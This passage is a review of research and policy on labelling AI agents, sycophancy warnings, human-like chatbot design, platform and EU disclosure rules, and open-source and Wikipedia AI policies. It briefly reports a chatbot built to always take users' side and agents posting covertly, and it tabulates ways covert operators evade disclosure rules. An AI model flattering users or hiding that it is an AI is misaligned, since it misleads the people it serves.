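Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels in live conversations. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. Some people saw no label, while others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The first read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, and the third added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

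The plain banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Most people probably learned nothing new from it, since they were using what looked like an ordinary chatbot. The two stronger warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals (*d* = −0.18 and −0.16) and made them see it as less objective (−0.11 for both). However, people felt just as understood and cared for, and they remained about as sure that they were in the right and about as unwilling to make amends.

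The experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the stronger warnings. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be worthwhile, and the confidence intervals for the warnings' effect on how right people felt included reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20.

### Why warmth can fall when persuasion doesn't

People value thanks and sympathy partly because of who offers them, which may be why AI labels reduced closeness and perceived empathy in the experiments described earlier. But an argument contains the same facts whoever wrote it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that a source label supplies a category, not evidence about the item itself. Readers who accept a sound argument from a machine aren't making a mistake, but those who don't check facts may accept an unsound one just as readily, and the label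 doesn't help them tell the two apart.

Flattery may still work on people who have seen a label, for a different reason. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect people's considered opinion of an AI, while flattery works by making them feel understood, a feeling the warnings did not reduce. They cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who had recognised it as insincere. People may also accept that a chatbot misleads users in general but doubt that it is misleading them.

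People may report a larger loss of trust than they feel. In most label studies, participants give their opinions after seeing the item, so the results can't show whether the label changed what they perceived or what they were willing to say. A participant who has just read a warning about an AI may report less trust because that seems the sensible answer.

Neither Gallegos and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues measured hostility toward the AI. The question about making amends came closest to measuring hostility toward people, and the labels did not clearly change the answers.

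Few studies have tested account labels on live platforms. The closest is the Reddit award experiment, in which an obvious bot got fewer thanks than an apparent person. It was a poor test of reliance, because an award contains no claim to believe or check, and a poor test of hostility, because few people insult an account that has just given them an award. Oda and colleagues nevertheless consider transparent labels essential for ethical reasons. That argument doesn't depend on whether labels change behaviour, because people may have a right to know what they are talking to even if they would respond in the same way.

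### What unlabelled accounts gain

Labels on some content can make people trust the rest too much. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that paired a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. Labelling the AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the false claims shown with them, but also less likely to believe the true ones. It also made people more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images. They seem to have taken the label as a sign of whether the claim was true, although it described only the image.

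Similarly, research by Pawelczyk and colleagues, cited in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, found that labels made AI content seem less authentic and nearby unlabelled content seem more authentic.

Labels could mislead a forum's users. In a hypothetical forum with 1,000 accounts, 200 are agents, and 40 of those are malicious. If 150 honest agents adopt a label and no malicious ones do, the 850 unlabelled accounts include all 40 malicious agents.

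| | Before labels | Unlabelled accounts after labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an account is an agent | 200/1,000 = 20% | 50/850 = 5.9% |
| Chance that an account is a malicious agent | 40/1,000 = 4% | 40/850 = 4.7% |

An unlabelled account would now be more likely to belong to a person, but members would be wrong to think it was safer, because only honest agents had been labelled.

In practice, platforms also leave much AI-generated content unlabelled. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded AI-generated images and videos that carried standard technical marks of their origin. The platforms labelled 61% of them. They had also labelled 33% of the public posts that experts identified as deepfakes. The paper cites an earlier audit of TikTok accounts run by AI agents, which found that creators had labelled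 30% of the posts and disclosed AI use in the captions of another 12%, while TikTok itself had labelled 1%.

In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, summarised in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), people who disclosed that they had used AI lost others' trust, whether or not a rule required disclosure. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), this happened even when others already suspected AI use. A forum member who admits to pasting a chatbot's answer may therefore be trusted less than one who hides it and isn't caught. Lower trust isn't the same as hostility, but it still gives people a reason to hide their AI use.

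AI labels may lower trust most in communities where people and agents mix. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes a study of human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling readers that an AI had written a profile lowered their trust only when they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

### Less human-like agents

If a human manner makes people rely on agents too much, removing it should help. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, first looked at what makes a chatbot seem human. In ten countries, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o for at least four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Almost 68% found it somewhat or completely human-like, even though everyone knew it was a chatbot and its instructions prevented it from claiming to be human.

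When participants explained their impressions in their own words, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or a soul. Removing an agent's name and portrait would leave most of the cues they mentioned in place.

A second experiment, with 400 people in each of six countries, varied the chatbot in two ways. Some participants chatted with a version that had a human name and emoji, an informal tone, and replies that varied in speed and length, and others with a version that had a robot emoji and fast, neutral replies. The chatbot was also either warm, with sympathy and friendly follow-up questions, or mainly factual. On a five-point scale, people rated the version with both sets of human-like features 0.39 points more human-like than the version with neither, and sent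 it more messages (*d* = 0.25).

Participants did not trust the most human-like version of the chatbot more than the least human-like one. In a game with real rewards, they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and the averages for the two versions were almost identical (*d* = 0.002). The researchers could rule out a difference of 0.20 or more. In the study by Kadambi and colleagues, however, warmth predicted how much people said they trusted a chatbot. People may report more trust in a friendly chatbot without risking more on it.

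The overall result may hide differences between countries. Human-like features raised reported trust in Brazil, while a human-like presentation without the added warmth lowered it in Japan. But each version had only about 100 participants per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory. The chats were also short and about food, so they can't show whether people would trust a human-like agent too much when they needed medical or financial advice.

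In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) studied onlookers' reactions instead. They used a language model to write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most, the chatbot showed one of 15 behaviours, such as sympathising, claiming to have a sister or reminding the user that it was an AI. In the rest, it had no special instructions. First 628 Americans rated the conversations, then 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria.

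Reminders that the chatbot was an AI made the American raters like it less and lowered their "cognitive trust", their willingness to rely on it for information or as a teammate. Companion-like behaviours had the same two effects overall, and the largest drops tended to come when the chatbot claimed a relationship with the user, for example by saying "my darling". A designer who wants people to rely less on an agent could therefore end up using either AI reminders or claims of a relationship. But the average effects of companion-like behaviour were small, with coefficients of −0.08 for liking and −0.13 for cognitive trust in the first study, and −0.04 for both in the second.

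The raters read somebody else's conversation with the chatbot rather than having their own, so their ratings may not accurately reflect how users feel. The ratings may be more informative about how people react on a forum, where most readers of an agent's reply are onlookers. However, the raters only said how much they would rely on the chatbot and never had to act on its advice.

However, experiments that recorded whether people followed an agent suggest that they may follow human-like agents less. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four such experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The more human-like they found the AI, the less often they switched to its answer. In the second, people faced moral choices, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges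 them. They liked the human-like agent more but followed the robotic one more. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people.

If this result holds, making an agent colder could increase reliance on it. Whether that helps depends on how accurate the agent is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colder manner raises the share of answers people accept from 50% to 60%, for right and wrong answers alike. If the agent gets 80 of 100 answers right, people will accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones. If it gets 40 right, they will accept four more right answers and six more wrong ones.

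The evidence for this danger is limited. Georgia Tech's article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, and participants in the fourth experiment, a self-driving car simulation, didn't consistently obey either kind of agent. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that human-like design made no difference to trust. It would be a mistake to assume that a robotic manner makes people either careful or obedient.

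A better argument for making agents less warm is that training a language model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic, as Ibrahim and two other colleagues have reported. People might therefore be more justified in relying on a less warm model. In their study of warning labels, Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that chatbots could present several points of view or ask questions before taking a side. These changes would improve the advice itself, but the study did not test them.

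Scott-Sharoni's third experiment comes closest to measuring hostility. People played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with an AI, and she expected them to retaliate against a human-like agent that failed to cooperate. Over time, people cooperated less with the human-like agent, while their cooperation with the robotic one stayed steady. People may hold an agent to human standards when it seems human and punish it for breaking them. If so, they might get less angry at a less human-like agent when it makes mistakes. None of these studies measured how participants treated other people afterwards, though Kim and McGill's experiments with robots suggest that human-like machines can make people slightly more callous toward workers.

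### Platform rules and disclosure law

Reddit and the EU both rely heavily on disclosure, but their rules differ in whom they cover. Both sets of rules leave gaps that a covert operator can use, lawfully or not.

| Measure | What it covers | How a covert operator can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's "App" label | Registered apps and other permitted automated accounts | Never register the account |
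| Reddit's human check | Accounts that show signs of automation | Avoid those signs, or have a person complete the check |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | AI systems that interact directly with people | Ignore the duty and stay anonymous, or have a person review and send the text |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content | Remove the mark, or use a tool that doesn't add one |
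| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deepfakes, and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Post in a purely personal capacity, or, for text, have a person review it and take editorial responsibility |

Reddit announced its measures in March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land. Help Net Security reports that developers can register their apps to receive the label. The label therefore mainly identifies operators who are willing to be identified.

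Suspected accounts can pass the human check with a face scan or a passkey, and Reddit was also considering World ID, which scans people's eyes or faces, according to Engadget. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes Huffman as saying the aim was to "confirm there is a person behind the account, not who that person is".

But a person can be behind an account without writing its posts. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) notes that Reddit checks accounts only if it suspects them, and that its rules allow people to use AI to write posts. The article argues that the University of Zurich's covert accounts would have passed a check, because each had a researcher behind it. Operators can also buy old accounts. In November 2026 one seller was asking about 56 cents for a Reddit account registered in 2022, so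 an account's age is weak evidence that its current user is honest.

There appears to be no published research on whether people whom Reddit wrongly suspects face more hostility from other members, or whether members are ruder to accounts with the "App" label.

The EU's rules apply more widely. Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the duty to mark AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Anyone who develops an AI system and offers it or puts it into service under their own name (a "provider") must design it to tell people that it is an AI. The Commission's guidelines list social media bots and coding agents among the systems covered. A notice hidden in the terms and conditions or a vague word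 such as "assistant" is not enough.

Providers can omit the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. The guidelines limit this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt, such as a coding assistant that only professional developers can use. The exception would apply less clearly to an agent in a public software project, because beginners can take part too.

The EU AI Act has wider gaps elsewhere. Its duty to disclose deepfakes does not apply to individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, even if they post the deepfakes on social media. Article 50(1) doesn't apply when someone reviews a chatbot's answer and posts it, because readers are then interacting with that person, not the chatbot. The Act also excludes systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research, though research ethics rules still apply. A team repeating the r/ChangeMyView experiment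 might try to rely on that exclusion.

The Act places no disclosure duty on platforms that only host AI content. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and suggests labeling deepfakes as one way to do so. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, that suggestion covers images, audio and video, so it offers little help with an agent that only writes text.

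The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But they go further than Reddit's label because an agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. With the operator's name, the maintainers in the matplotlib dispute would have known whom to ask to switch the agent off, but angry readers would also have had a person to attack. Nobody seems to have tested whether naming operators reduces hostility or only redirects it.

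## Whether community rules can protect people without making them hostile

A disclosure label shows members what an account is and leaves them to decide how to treat it. A community can also set rules for what a contribution must include before anyone spends time on it, without regulating tone. For instance, it might require a test with every bug fix or limit how many changes one account can submit at once. A maintainer who can reject an untested change in ten seconds loses less time to bad work, so has less reason to be angry, and doesn't have to take anyone's word that the code works.

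Most open-source projects had no written rules on AI in early 2026. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found policies in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% (92 projects) allowed AI help, 51% required contributors to disclose it, and 74% required human involvement, such as reviewing and understanding the code.

A larger follow-up, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, covers 281 policies. About 83% permitted or encouraged AI in code and 15% forbade it. The rules on conversation were stricter, with 28% banning AI-written comments and discussion and only 14% permitting them.

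### What the rules ask for, and whom they burden

A rule that every contribution needs a responsible person gives reviewers someone to question. Hora and colleagues quote a policy from Mastodon, a social network, that makes the human contributor "the sole party responsible for the contribution". Under such a rule, matplotlib's maintainers could have kept the agent's pull request closed until its operator came forward. Contributors who fear harassment would not need to give their legal names. They could use a long-standing pseudonym, as long as they answered questions under it.

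Naming a person doesn't guarantee that they understand the code. In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) similarly consider disclosure useful for transparency but a weak sign that the contributor has taken ownership of the work.

Under an evidence rule, contributors must supply something a reviewer can check, such as a test. One project that Hora and colleagues followed revised its policy to "gate contributions on evidence, not permission". Robles and German explain that this works better for code than for bug reports. A test can separate correct code from incorrect code, but a report of an imaginary bug looks real until somebody spends time trying to reproduce it. Matplotlib, NumPy and several other projects therefore accept disclosed AI code but refuse AI-written bug reports.

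Rules that require evidence are hardest on beginners, who may never have written a test. A template and a worked example could help them. Contributors can also fake some kinds of evidence. A mentor quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) described AI-generated screenshots of an interface that did not exist. Evidence that the project can reproduce on its own computers is safer than evidence that somebody has to accept without checking.

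Limits on how much people can submit protect reviewers' time directly. The software project Kyverno adopted an AI policy after a maintainer reported "20 PRs opened in 15 minutes", according to CNCF's *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026). If each pull request takes half an hour to review, those 15 minutes created ten hours of work. The project behind the coding tool Kilo Code asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at a time. That limit would have reduced the work to an hour and a half. A newcomer with one change to offer would hardly notice it. Its main weakness is that an operator can get around it by opening more accounts.

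A short standard reply saves the maintainer's time and patience. It could read: "Thanks. We only review fixes that come with a test. Please add one and reopen this." The same reply works for a person or an agent, so the maintainer doesn't have to guess which one wrote the code. Some projects skip the reply. The database project rqlite warns that it may close apparent "AI slop" (low-quality AI output) without comment.

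But a beginner who has misunderstood the rules learns nothing from silence. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which about 30% of people whose pull requests had failed said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again.

Moderators who remove suspected agents will sometimes remove people, who then need a way to correct the mistake. The Vitest software-testing project marks pull requests that seem fully automated as "maybe automated" and closes them after three days unless a real person responds. A wrongly suspected contributor can therefore prevent the closure with one comment. An agent could also reply while posing as a person, so the rule mainly filters out accounts that nobody is watching.

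In the advice column computer etiquette, *community forum moderation* (2026) recommends that a forum publish its policy, admit that it will make mistakes, and let people it has wrongly removed get in touch. It also warns that volunteer moderators can't keep checking whether every member is human. People who are wrongly removed still have to notice the removal and ask for a review, so an appeal should require as little of them as possible.

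A few projects address agents directly. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tells fully autonomous agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. Such an instruction places no burden on newcomers, but it works only if the agent reads and obeys it.

### The effect on newcomers

Established contributors can often rely on their reputation, which newcomers don't have. Robles and German found that 17 of 209 projects explicitly distinguished new contributors from regular ones. Five, including the terminal program Ghostty, let trusted maintainers use AI under looser rules than outsiders. This is a reasonable use of evidence about past conduct, but it applies the strictest rules to people who are still learning how the project works.

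Projects also turn to severe measures more often than mild ones. Hora and colleagues counted 188 mentions of countermeasures against AI slop in the policies they studied. Of these, 91 were for closing pull requests with little or no review, 39 for banning users, three for publicly denouncing offenders, and only three for limiting the number of pull requests. Ghostty's public list blocks people from contributing again, and other projects may consult it, so a beginner listed by mistake could be blocked from those projects too. The researchers consider it unclear how such measures affect legitimate contributors.

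Newcomers were already having less success before most of these rules existed. Afroz and colleagues used 2023 and 2024 data from 294 projects to forecast what merge rates would have been in 2025 if nothing had changed. The actual rate for one-time contributors, who submitted only one pull request to a project, was 18% below the forecast (roughly 41% instead of 50%). For people who submitted more than one, it was about 3% below.

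As a check, Afroz and colleagues reran the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024. They found no significant break in the figures for pull requests, so the 2025 result is less likely to be a quirk of the method. The cause is still uncertain because they did not observe who had used AI and can't rule out other changes in 2025, such as growth in the number of GitHub users.

The fall is also poor evidence about the effect of AI policies, because the study did not compare projects with and without them. Most policies probably came too late to explain it. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted to AI rules, of which eight were created in 2025 and 84 in 2026.

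The greater worry is what Afroz and colleagues call a "rigidity trap", in which a project protects its reviewers by making it harder for outsiders to take part, then slowly runs out of new maintainers. The damage takes years to show because beginners take years to become maintainers. The study does not show that any project has declined in this way, but some have already closed one of the ways outsiders can contribute. In January 2026 the cURL project, which maintains a data-transfer tool, ended a six-year programme that paid people for finding security flaws, after the share of valid reports dropped from about one in six to between one in 20 and one in 30. Ending the programme singled nobody out, but honest researchers lost their payments too.

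In a survey of 229 people who work on open-source software, Afroz and colleagues asked which remedies respondents would be likely to adopt:

| Remedy | Likely to adopt |
|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests | 73% |
| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs, without review | 71% |
| Checking that contributors understand their work | 67% |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% |
| Asking for plans or permission before review | 62% |
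| Relying on verified identity or a member's endorsement | 39% |
| Sharing the first look at submissions among more people | 34% |

Of these remedies, sharing the work among more people would do the most to keep projects open to newcomers, but it has the least support because projects lack the volunteers it requires. Identity checks are also unpopular. That may be good for newcomers, who would need to know someone already to get an endorsement.

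Afroz and colleagues suggest asking contributors to explain why a change is needed and which alternatives they considered. A newcomer who has engaged with the project could answer easily. Agents may learn to answer these questions too, and the researchers say future work should find out how quickly.

### What happened after projects adopted policies

Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich studied the effects of 385 AI policies more directly. According to Hora and colleagues, the three researchers found that projects that adopted a policy had more disclosure of AI use, more engagement by maintainers and richer discussion during review. Rahman and colleagues report that adoption was also associated with differences in code quality.

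These are associations. A project may write a policy because its maintainers have become more active, and active maintainers would discuss code more anyway. The rise in disclosure is easier to attribute to the rules, since many of them demand it. But contributors may be admitting to AI use that they previously kept quiet, which doesn't mean that reviewers check their work better. Richer discussion could mean careful questions or longer arguments. To find out whether policies protect people without making them hostile, researchers would also need to measure rudeness and the number of flaws that reviewers miss.

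### Good faith on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has had to fit rules on AI alongside its existing guideline *Assume good faith*, under which editors should assume that others are "not deliberately trying to hurt Wikipedia", even when they do harm. Editors may drop the assumption when there is obvious evidence against it, such as vandalism. The guideline concerns motives, so it doesn't oblige anyone to believe a claim. On the guideline's talk page, one editor complained that others had cited it when a reader merely asked for help checking a source. The editor replied that good faith doesn't mean "we abdicate verifiability".

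In March 2026 English Wikipedia barred editors from using text generated by a language model in new or existing articles, as Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Editors approved the rule by 40 votes to 2, according to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles*.

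The change was partly a response to agents. Earlier that month, a suspected agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the rule, told Reporters' Lab (2026) that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause disruption on a larger scale than a person.

An editor can follow both the AI rule and the good-faith guideline by removing a paragraph because a model wrote it, while still assuming that the person who added it meant to help. The AI rules also give some protection to people under suspicion. Wikipedia's page on writing articles with large language models says that some editors naturally write like a model, and it requires evidence beyond style before anyone imposes a sanction. It advises checking whether the text follows the site's content rules and looking at the editor's other recent edits.

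On discussion pages, editors may close a topic if no human is willing to put the ideas in their own words. They reopen it once the person who started it rewrites it in their own words, according to *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*. This gives people a way to appeal without having to admit they used AI. The rule is harder on people who used a model because their English is weak. Some software projects avoid that problem by allowing AI for translation.

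Wikipedia's information page on large language models describes an informal social contract, under which editors put effort into their work so that others don't have to clean up after them. Someone who pastes in unchecked text breaks this contract, whether the text came from a chatbot or a poor website. Code contributors and reviewers have a similar understanding. Nobody seems to have measured whether editors have become ruder or more polite since March.

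### Prompts to check a claim

Rules on contributions don't help if members believe a popular post before anybody asks for evidence. In *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied when members ask for it. They collected 865 threads from January and early February 2026 in two Reddit forums about AI agents. Members of r/moltbook mostly speculated about what agents can do, while members of r/openclaw mostly discussed how to run them. The researchers searched the comments for signs of checking, such as a link, the word "source" or the phrase "I checked".

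They then compared the highest-scoring quarter of threads in each forum with the rest. These are the results for the r/moltbook threads in which somebody did eventually check:

| Time since the post | Highest-scoring threads with a check | Other threads with a check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 27% | 72% |
| 6 hours | 57% | 87% |
| 24 hours | 81% | 93% |

In r/openclaw, checks often came almost immediately, though long delays were again more common in popular threads. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that readers take a high score as a sign that a claim is sound, and that an early, unchecked story then becomes hard to correct.

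The study is descriptive and doesn't show that popularity delays checking. First checks may come later in popular threads simply because those threads stay active longer. If a thread is active for only an hour, any check must come within that hour, and the percentages exclude threads that were never checked. A post on r/moltbook also needed only six points to count as popular. The study didn't measure what readers believed or compare claims made by agents with claims made by people.

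Shi and DiFranzo make a reasonable case for "epistemic friction", a small obstacle that makes people stop and think. For instance, once a thread passes a certain score without a source, the site could show a note asking whether anyone has one. They did not test such a prompt, but they cite research in which reminders to think about accuracy generally worked better than corrections made after people had read a false claim.

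Showing a prompt like this on every popular thread that lacks a source also avoids accusing anyone of lying or of being a machine. A member who asks for a source can point to the prompt, which may make the request feel less like an insult. However, people may learn to ignore the prompt, as they do cookie notices.

### Whether rules about AI encourage contempt

Any rule that singles out AI might lead members to think that agents, and people who write like them, deserve less respect. Some policies make that conclusion easy to reach. Robles and German quote the maintainer of the screensaver collection XScreenSaver: "If you didn't bother writing it, I'm not going to bother reading it." A member who adopts that attitude may apply it to the next stiffly worded message, which could come from a person writing in a second language.

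A community can aim its rules at conduct and apply them to everyone. The Python library Requests threatens to ban accounts that behave like bots, for example by submitting pull requests in bulk, "whether they belong to a human or not". Reviewers who enforce this rule don't have to decide whether an account belongs to a human or a bot, which people are bad at telling. In August 2026, developers of the operating system Debian rejected a ban on AI and chose to encourage disclosure without requiring it. According to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, reviewers there still have to judge a submission by the proposed change itself.

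Conduct rules would address the most common reason for banning AI. Of the 42 projects that Robles and German classed as prohibiting it, 34 cited the burden on maintainers, which rules that require evidence and limit volume address. But 15 cited community trust and culture, and eight raised ethical objections, such as the energy AI uses or the treatment of workers who label its training data. A well-tested change will not satisfy a project that objects on those grounds.

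There is also some evidence that AI work can be identified without provoking contempt. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 saved changes to code. Those that openly credited an AI tool drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments, but the tone of the responses stayed neutral. This is also only an association, because developers chose whether to give credit and may have done so mainly in projects where they expected a friendly response. The changes also came from people using AI tools, and reviewers may react differently to an agent acting alone.

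Neutral wording doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since reviewers can enforce a rule more strictly against accounts they suspect. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, some reviewers said they changed how they scrutinise work when it was hard to see a person taking responsibility for it. Neutral wording is also not enough when the purpose of a task depends on a person doing it, so the rule has to mention AI. The compiler project LLVM, like matplotlib, reserves its "good first issues" for newcomers to learn from, and it bars AI tools from them. A test can show whether the code works, but not whether a beginner learned anything from writing it. A rule that mentions AI can still give the reason without insulting anyone, as LLVM's does.

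### A trial that could settle the question

A randomised trial could test labels and evidence rules together. In one possible design, researchers would assign communities at random to one of four arms: a label on agents' accounts, an evidence rule for all members, both, or neither. They would assign whole communities because members see and copy one another's behaviour. Members would agree in advance to some agents' posts containing harmless planted mistakes, which would avoid the deception of the r/ChangeMyView experiment.

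| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Unchecked reliance | Share of members who act on a planted wrong answer without opening its source or running a test |
| Rudeness to agents | Ratings of replies to agents, by judges who don't know which arm the community is in |
| Rudeness to people | The same ratings for replies to people |
| Wrong accusations | How often members call someone an agent when the researchers have confirmed that the account is a person's |

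The researchers should plant correct answers too. Otherwise, a rule that led members to reject everything from an agent would look like a success.

Suppose that 40% of members rely on the wrong answer unchecked when there is neither a label nor a rule, and that the researchers want to detect a fall to 30%. For an 80% chance of finding it with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of members needed in each arm is:

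(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

This assumes that members behave independently, but members of the same community tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information than a stranger would. The intra-cluster correlation measures this resemblance. If it is 0.05 and the researchers study 20 members per community, they must multiply the sample by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95. Each arm then needs about 690 members, or 35 communities, and the whole trial needs 140 communities.

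Studying more members in each community would help little. With 100 members from each, the multiplier would rise to 5.95, and the researchers would still need 21 communities per arm.

A trial large enough to detect safer reliance might still miss a rise in hostility. If 10% of members are normally rude to another person at least once during the trial, 690 members per arm could rule out a rise of about six percentage points, assuming the same correlation and no true effect. A rise of three points could easily go unnoticed, although in a large forum it would mean many more insults. The researchers would need to set the largest acceptable rise before the trial starts, as in the trial of bluntness.

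They should also record how many newcomers post a second time. A rule that drove beginners away could leave a careful, polite community that scored well on all four outcomes.
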